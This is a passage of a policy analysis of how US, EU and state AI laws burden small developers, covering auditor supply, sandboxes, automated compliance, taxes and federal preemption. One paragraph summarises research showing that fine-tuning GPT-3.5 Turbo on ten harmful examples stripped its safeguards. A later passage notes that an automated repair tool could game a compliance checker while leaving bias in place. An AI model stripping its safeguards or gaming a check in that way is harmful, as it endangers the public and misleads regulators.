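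A startup that builds on another company's model would be worse off still if it lost access to that model. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, now before the US House of Representatives, an emergency order against a frontier model also covers versions that others have made by fine-tuning it, unless the order exempts them. An order could therefore cover a startup's product because of a danger in somebody else's model. However, Anthropic's models were suspended in June without any such law, and a law that required hearings and written reasons might make suspensions more predictable.

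A frontier-safety law could also reduce the supply of open-weight models. A developer earns little directly from a model it gives away, so even a modest legal risk may lead it to keep the weights private. The July text lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a change that can require a new public report. The report is inexpensive to produce, but the risk assessment behind it might not be, and it could lead the developer to withhold the weights. The law would be working as intended if the model were dangerous, but if it were harmless, startups and volunteers would lose something they can't afford to replace.

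The duties may also come to apply to small developers as they grow. The guide on Mondaq cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The projections are for models, not companies, and most of the expensive duties also have financial thresholds. But a company that reaches the FRONTIER Act's thresholds gets less time to prepare than its older rivals had.

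| Duty in the July text | Company already above the line when the law passes | Company that crosses it years later |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | One year | 90 days |
| Hire a yearly auditor | One year | 90 days |
| Hire a licensed verifier (very large developers only) | One year after the first verifier with spare capacity gets its license | 90 days |

A growing company can start preparing before it reaches the threshold, but it cannot control whether an auditor is available. This gives incumbents an advantage, though probably an unintended one.

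### Whether there would be enough auditors

Most of the people best qualified to audit a frontier developer work for one or used to. The FRONTIER Act rules out many of them by requiring verifiers to be independent of the industry. If only a few organizations qualify, the largest developers can book them first and outbid smaller rivals.

The bill partly anticipates a shortage of verifiers. The duty to hire a licensed verifier does not begin until one has spare capacity. Verifiers may subcontract specialized work, and nobody can sue them over a catastrophe unless they committed willful misconduct, which should encourage more organizations to enter the market. GAO, the congressional audit office, would report every year on how many verifiers there are, whether they can meet demand and what keeps new ones out. Fathom, which championed the idea, expects a competitive market.

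These protections help newcomers less than they seem to. The bill requires a check for spare capacity only once, when the first verifier gets its license. A developer that joins the top tier later has 90 days even if every verifier is fully booked. Companies in the middle tier can use an unlicensed auditor, but that auditor must have experience with experts in frontier-model safety, so both tiers would compete for the same people. GAO's report would cover only the licensed verifiers.

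A middle-tier lab that found an auditor three months late could in theory owe $90 million in fines, more than the $50 million in three-year revenue that helps put it in that tier. But it could keep selling while it looked for one, because the audit is not a condition of release. Sacks's queue better describes proposals that require approval before release, such as the MONITOR Act.

Looser requirements for auditors would ease a shortage, and Anthropic's draft would only make evaluators register. But Bullock warned that without licenses, they would compete to offer labs the cheapest and least bothersome audits. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, told a December panel that lawmakers have yet to define what an AI audit should measure. Until they do, it is hard to train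 auditors or to tell a good one from a bad one.

### Whether the market would concentrate

Only a few companies build frontier AI, mainly because it is so expensive. If the basic duties cost a new developer $150,000 a year, they add less than 0.2% to the roughly $110 million cost of one training run at the American threshold. If heavier duties cost $3 million a year, they would add about 1% to the AI spending of a lab at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's middle tier. Costs of this size will seldom keep a company from competing.

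The same lab spends about $28 million a month, so waiting one month for approval would cost it as much as nine years of those duties. Requiring approval before release is therefore a bigger concern for competition than requiring reports and audits.

Fortune (2026) answered Sacks by pointing out that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. But an industry can thrive without small firms. Two companies make most of the world's large airliners, for example, though this is probably due more to the cost of designing an aircraft than to safety rules.

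Evidence from the GDPR suggests that a broad law can increase concentration among companies that sell AI applications, at least for some months. Concentration has its own dangers, because it gives a few executives a great deal of power and one flawed model can affect most customers at once. But it also leaves the government fewer companies to watch, so a safety regulator may mind it less than a competition regulator would.

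### When large companies speak for small ones

Supporters of regulation make the opposite accusation, that large companies use small ones as an excuse to escape rules. In 2025, for example, Clark of Anthropic warned that New York's RAISE Act could impose multi-million-dollar fines for minor violations and posed a real risk to smaller companies. Bores replied that the bill's $100 million spending threshold excluded such companies.

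Utah had a similar dispute in 2026. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed a bill with much the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law. The White House said it was "categorically opposed" and called the bill unfixable, and the bill died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Given those thresholds, protecting ordinary startups can't have been a good reason to oppose it.

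Some appeals to small firms are sincere. Schruers argues that inconsistent state laws are particularly costly for smaller businesses, and he is right about laws on AI uses, because a small firm has to read every state's version. Venture investors lose money when the startups they fund fail, and the startups in the Little Tech Association represent their own interests.

The main federal plans to override state laws would do little to reduce what small developers pay. The draft Great American AI Act, from which the FRONTIER Act came, would block state laws on how developers build models but not those on how people use AI, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. A startup that trains its own generative model might no longer have to publish the summary of training data that California requires. But the ten-person firm with the hiring tool in the earlier example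 would save none of the $65,000 a year that rules in Colorado, Illinois, New York City and California added to its costs.

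## Ways to lower the cost without lowering the protection

Exempting a firm from a duty removes the protection along with the cost. Other measures keep the duty and try to reduce the fixed cost, delay or uncertainty it creates. Some of these could help the ten-person firm with the hiring tool more than any current plan to override state laws.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A sandbox mainly reduces uncertainty. The firm shows a regulator its product before launch, agrees on a test plan, and hears objections while changes are still easy to make. Under the EU's AI Act, small firms have priority and usually pay nothing. At the end, the authority writes a report that the firm can use as evidence when it assesses its own product. The firm remains liable for any harm to people in the test, and the authority can stop the test if it finds a serious risk that nobody can reduce.

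The best evidence on sandboxes comes from finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first one in 2016, and *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) examines the firms that entered it. The study compares early entrants with later ones, because a regulator tends to pick promising firms that might have raised more money anyway. After entering, firms raised 15% more capital, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and to file patents. Cornelli and colleagues attribute these gains to lower regulatory costs and to investors knowing more about the firms.

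For an AI startup that would otherwise raise $2 million, 15% is $300,000, twice the hypothetical firm's yearly fixed cost of compliance. The effect may well be smaller in AI, because most financial firms need a license before they can sell anything, whereas the maker of a hiring tool assesses itself. The study measured firms' funding and survival, so it can't show whether the sandbox made customers safer.

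Sandboxes also admit few firms. In its first two rounds, the British sandbox received 146 applications and accepted 50, of which 41 went on to testing. The firms admitted get a head start over the rest. If the ten-person firm had to delay its launch by two months to take part, the delay would cost it $300,000, as much as it might hope to gain.

Protection suffers if officials start to treat the firms they have coached as their own projects, or if a firm advertises its place in the sandbox as official approval. Publishing the final reports would help with both problems, but the AI Act allows this only if the firm and the authority agree.

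### Templates and help desks

A free template saves a firm some of the work of finding out what to write. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill of June 2026, would have the standards agency NIST make one for documenting AI models. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists fields such as the model's name, release date, training data cutoff and terms of service. Any developer could fill those in in an afternoon. For a hiring tool, the expensive part is finding out whether the data represent the applicants it will score, and a template can't help with that. A template can also weaken protection if firms paste in stock answers and stop thinking about their own product.

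Help desks could save more, depending on how far firms can rely on the answers. The European Commission opened one for the AI Act in October 2025. In the earlier example of a possible $1.5 million redesign, an official might need only a few hours to determine whether the redesign is necessary. But if the answer doesn't bind the authority that enforces the law, the firm still carries some of the risk and may still drop the feature. Regulators dislike binding themselves because a firm can leave out awkward facts. The US tax service reasonably solves this by issuing rulings that bind it only if the taxpayer described the facts accurately.

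### Publicly funded testing and computing

California's SB 53 created a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster, preferably at the University of California. The consortium's report is due by January 1, 2027, and this part of the law depends on funding from the legislature. CalCompute would mostly make research and training cheaper. It would lower compliance costs only if startups could use it to run legally required tests.

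The Great American AI Act comes closer to that. It would set up a program in which national laboratories, NIST and companies develop automated tests that others can repeat, and a national pool of computing power and data open to small companies. But users of the national laboratories would have to reimburse them unless the Secretary of Commerce waived the charge, so a small developer might not be able to afford to use them. The draft has since become 11 bills. The House Science Committee approved those assigned to it in July, but as of mid-September none had reached the House floor, Saxena reports.

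Government testing makes the most sense for dangerous abilities. A ten-person biology startup is unlikely to employ experts on bioweapons, and the public is better off if few companies do. A government laboratory can bring these experts and their test methods together in one secure place.

Developers may still ignore the result of a free test, however. The startup in the lawsuit example has little financial reason to withhold its model even if the test shows that it is dangerous. Free tests for grave risks therefore need to be paired with a law that requires developers to take them and to fix or withhold any model that fails.

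Volunteers need a different kind of help because they have no revenue to cover fixed costs. The draft would fund security work by maintainers of widely used open-source software that the government considers critical, which would exclude most hobby projects. It would also require large frontier developers to give those maintainers access to their models for security work. This is one of the few proposals that moves resources from the largest developers to the smallest.

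### Putting duties on the model's supplier

Suppose 1,000 startups build on the same model, and each spends $20,000 testing whether the model would help with a cyberattack. Together they spend $20 million to get much the same answer. If the model's supplier ran a far more thorough test for $1 million and passed on the whole cost, each startup would pay $1,000. The supplier also knows how it trained the model and can fix a fault for everyone at once.

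Shifting duties from small developers to the model's supplier works well when the danger lies in the model itself, as it mostly does for catastrophic risk, but less well for hiring. Whether a startup's CV-screening tool is biased depends on the startup's instructions to the model, the score below which the tool hides an applicant, and who applies. The supplier can pass on what it knows about the training data, but it can't test the startup's product if it hasn't seen it.

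The arrangement also weakens once a customer changes the model. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's own service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. The model then complied with nearly any harmful request. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its safeguards, though by less. A startup that only wants a politer customer-service assistant could therefore undo some of the supplier's safety work without noticing.

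Fine-tuning on ten examples takes far less than a third of the original training compute, the threshold above which a customer takes on duties under the EU's guidelines. This rule spares small developers a great deal of work, but it means that the supplier has tested the original model while nobody has to test the fine-tuned version that the public uses. A modest remedy would be for the supplier to provide an automatic safety test that customers rerun after fine-tuning. A supplier that hosts the model could require this, but one that has published the weights could only recommend it.

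The US House of Representatives' July text of the FRONTIER Act would extend an emergency order suspending a model beyond its fine-tuned copies to any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs, unless the order makes an exception. This closes a loophole, but it could also take a startup's smaller model off the market even if that model did not inherit the danger.

### Letting AI do the compliance work

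Most of the work the AI Act requires of the ten-person firm happens at a computer, and AI agents can already do a good part of it. O'Keefe and Frazier call this automated compliance. Their examples include running safety tests, using one model to attack another and find its weaknesses, monitoring for incidents, tracking changes in the law, filing reports and writing to regulators.

If AI can do a share a of the work and saves a share s of the cost of that part, then:

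remaining fixed cost = F × (1 − a × s)

For the ten-person firm, F is $150,000. If AI can do 60% of the work and cuts the cost of that work by 90%, the firm pays $69,000. Of that, $60,000 is for duties AI can't perform, so it would remain even if the AI were free. The saving per customer is still larger for a small firm than for a large one.

O'Keefe and Frazier disagree with Paul Ohm, a law professor who expects compliance costs to fall almost to zero, and point to several duties that software cannot take over. Somebody has to guard a data center, and some safety tests require people to try to provoke the model themselves. AI also cannot shorten a waiting period, such as a proposed six-month gap before a developer may release the weights of its most advanced models. At $150,000 a month, six months of waiting would cost the ten-person firm $900,000 regardless of its software.

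### Rules that wait until compliance is cheap

O'Keefe and Frazier also propose an "automatability trigger", under which a legislature passes a rule now but it takes effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying. Their example is a bill that would punish anyone who exports certain model weights without permission. It covers models that cost more than $10 million to train and that make an untrained person 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halve the cost of doing so. Checking a model for this ability currently takes human experts, whom a small developer may not be able to afford.

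The duty would begin one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test existed which any covered firm could buy for at most $10,000 per model. The test would have to explain its result in a form that people could review. It could wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models and miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones. (All the numbers are placeholders.)

Unlike a size exemption, the trigger limits what every covered firm pays. It also means software companies can expect a market for such tests. But even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. If one model in 1,000 is dangerous, a test that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will raise about ten false alarms for each dangerous model. Each false alarm could mean that a small developer has to hire the human experts it was trying to avoid.

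Proving the other error rate may be close to impossible. To be 95% confident that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, officials would have to run it on about 300 of them without a miss. Nobody has 300 models that can help a novice make a pathogen, and building them to check the test would be reckless. The Secretary might never be able to make the finding honestly, so the rule might never take effect.

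O'Keefe and Frazier accept that a trigger could bring a rule in too late if dangerous abilities arrive before the tools to check for them. They also warn that a malicious developer could use the automated test as a guide while training a model to be dangerous. A trigger seems to suit paperwork rules, where a late start does limited harm, better than rules on pandemic risks. Much of the problem of lateness could be fixed by adding a final date, so that the duty would begin when compliance became cheap or on that date, whichever came first. If the date came first, public money could cover the extra cost for small developers until compliance became cheap.

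One proposal would reward firms that use an approved tool properly, with fewer inspections or a presumption of compliance that the regulator can rebut. A small firm could then qualify for this safe harbor by buying a tool instead of building its own. The scheme would need several competing suppliers, because a single approved one could charge whatever it liked.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) describes what the technology would have to do. An "Inspector" would check whether a system complies, and a "Mechanic" would repair it. For example, if the Inspector finds too many errors in a hiring tool's training data, it identifies which dataset breaks which provision. The Mechanic then cleans the data or adjusts the model, and the Inspector checks again. They repeat this until the system passes, and start over when the product or the law changes.

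Marino and Lane regard this as inevitable, partly because of cost. One figure they cite, that the AI Act could account for up to 17% of a system's total expense, is the misused estimate from 2021. Their other, better reason is that a product updated every week will have changed again by the time a human finishes checking it.

They worry most about an Inspector that passes a system which breaks the law, since the Mechanic then does nothing. This could happen because information is missing. A startup that rents its model may have to rely on what the supplier says about the training data, and checking such claims without access to the data is still an open research problem. A Mechanic that keeps making changes until the system passes may also find one that gets it past the Inspector but leaves the bias in place. A human should at least check a sample of the repairs, which adds back some of the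 cost.

### Taxes in place of mandates

A tax turns a fixed cost into one that grows with sales. If the hiring-tool law charged $500 a year per customer and required nothing else, the ten-person firm would owe $30,000 and the thousand-person firm $3 million, and neither would gain a price advantage. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, add that even small firms already file taxes, so they can often meet a new tax without hiring a compliance team, and that the government already knows how to collect and audit taxes. In the United States, many tax measures can also pass the Senate with a simple majority, while other bills often need 60 votes.

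But a flat charge per customer gives nobody a reason to make a tool fairer, because the charge is the same for a biased tool as for a fair one. The tax would have to depend on how biased the tool is, which would require testing it, and the tax was supposed to avoid the cost of testing. Faivre and Cen consider discrimination and loss of privacy poor candidates for taxation. Most people would agree that a company shouldn't be able to pay for permission to discriminate.

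Taxes suit harms that a meter can measure. Virginia has approved a tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use, apparently the first in the United States, according to Faivre and Cen. Such a tax would affect small developers only by slightly raising the price of computing.

For catastrophic risk, one advantage of a tax charged in advance over a lawsuit is that a firm with little money can't escape it by going bankrupt after the disaster. A tax equal to the expected damage would give the startup in the lawsuit example the same reason to test as mandatory insurance would. Setting the tax would be difficult because officials would need to know how likely a disaster is.

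A simpler use of a tax is to raise money for the public testing described above. Faivre and Cen list funding oversight as one of the three main reasons to tax AI. A 1% levy on a $110 million training run would raise $1.1 million, enough for 110 tests at $10,000 each. Large developers would then pay for tests that small ones need, although they might move some training abroad if the levy were much higher. Faivre and Cen see taxes as a complement to rules, which seems right.

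### One national rule in place of many

A national rule could remove the cost of reading and comparing state laws, a cost that reusing paperwork does not reduce. Whether such a rule helps a small developer depends on which state laws it overrides.

President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, doesn't displace any state AI law by itself. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and cut off part of a federal broadband fund to states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the argument of Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that an order can't repeal a statute, but lawsuits and lost money can still persuade a legislature to change one. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024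 act, and the state replaced it before any court decided the suits. Colorado's governor had wanted changes since 2024, so it is hard to say how much the pressure mattered.

The Great American AI Act would impose a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. It would block the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office says it would also block California's law on training-data summaries and parts of its law on marking AI-generated content.

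Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects courts to go further and look at what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did when it struck down California's ban on the sale of certain meat. The Court found that the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which only federal law may regulate. By the same logic, courts would strike down a state rule on selling an AI product if the developer could obey it only by training the model differently. The laws Bullock thinks they would almost certainly strike down include Colorado's 2026 act, some of California's privacy rules on automated decisions, and a Texas law that, among other things, bans developing AI to make child sexual abuse material.

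If he is right, the draft would help the ten-person firm a little after all. The firm could save at most the $30,000 a year that the rules in Colorado and California added to its costs, or 14% of its $215,000 total. But states could not respond to new dangers from AI development until the three years had passed. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose own bill the White House opposed, called three years "a lifetime in AI", Keith reports. He was also among 203 lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against the freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast.

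The FRONTIER Act's clause is narrower but has no expiry date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of that risk, and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) says the clause is aimed at the three states' frontier-safety laws. According to a later release from Trahan's office, this narrowing won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge.

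The federal bill's clause barring state audits related to catastrophic risk could affect small developers, because it protects anyone who builds or trains an AI model, while the bill's duties start at 10^26 operations. If a state wanted to require an outside safety test for small biology models, the clause could block it, and the bill would not require such a test either. The state could argue that its law falls outside the clause because the bill defines catastrophic risk as a danger from frontier models only, and a court would have to decide. Congress could settle the matter now by limiting the clause to developers the bill regulates.

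Trahan's November revision would make the federal rules a minimum standard, overriding only weaker state laws, Broadband Breakfast reports. Much depends on who decides which law is stricter when, for example, a state requires faster incident reports but no audits. A frontier developer could have to follow the federal law and several state laws, which is what the industry wanted to avoid.

| Federal measure | State laws it would displace | Yearly saving for the ten-person firm |
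|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly | None, unless a state gives way or loses in court |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Frontier-safety laws and some rules on training data and content marking; more on Bullock's reading | Nothing, or at most $30,000 on Bullock's reading |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Frontier-safety laws | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act, November 2026 revision | Frontier-safety laws weaker than the federal one | Nothing |

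Supporters of a single national rule still cite the burden on startups, although the bills to create one mostly leave the hiring laws in place. Nathan Leamer, who runs a group affiliated with the political network Leading the Future, told Semafor's *Debatable* that about 1,200 state proposals and laws had created a patchwork that was "virtually impossible for startups and entrepreneurs to navigate". Most of those were bills that never passed. The technology trade group CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

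CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which CCIA assumes rather than measures. The estimate can't be used to work out what a ten-person firm would save.

To help small developers, a national rule would have to cover hiring, lending and the other listed uses. Suppose Congress replaced the four sets of American hiring rules with a single rule that required a yearly independent bias audit and cost the firm an extra $40,000. The firm would save $25,000 of the $65,000 that the American rules now add, and it would avoid having to read 40 more state laws at $5,000 each. Applicants across the country would gain an audit that only New York City now requires. If Congress removed the state rules without replacing them, the firm would save the whole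 $65,000, but applicants would lose the protection those rules provide.
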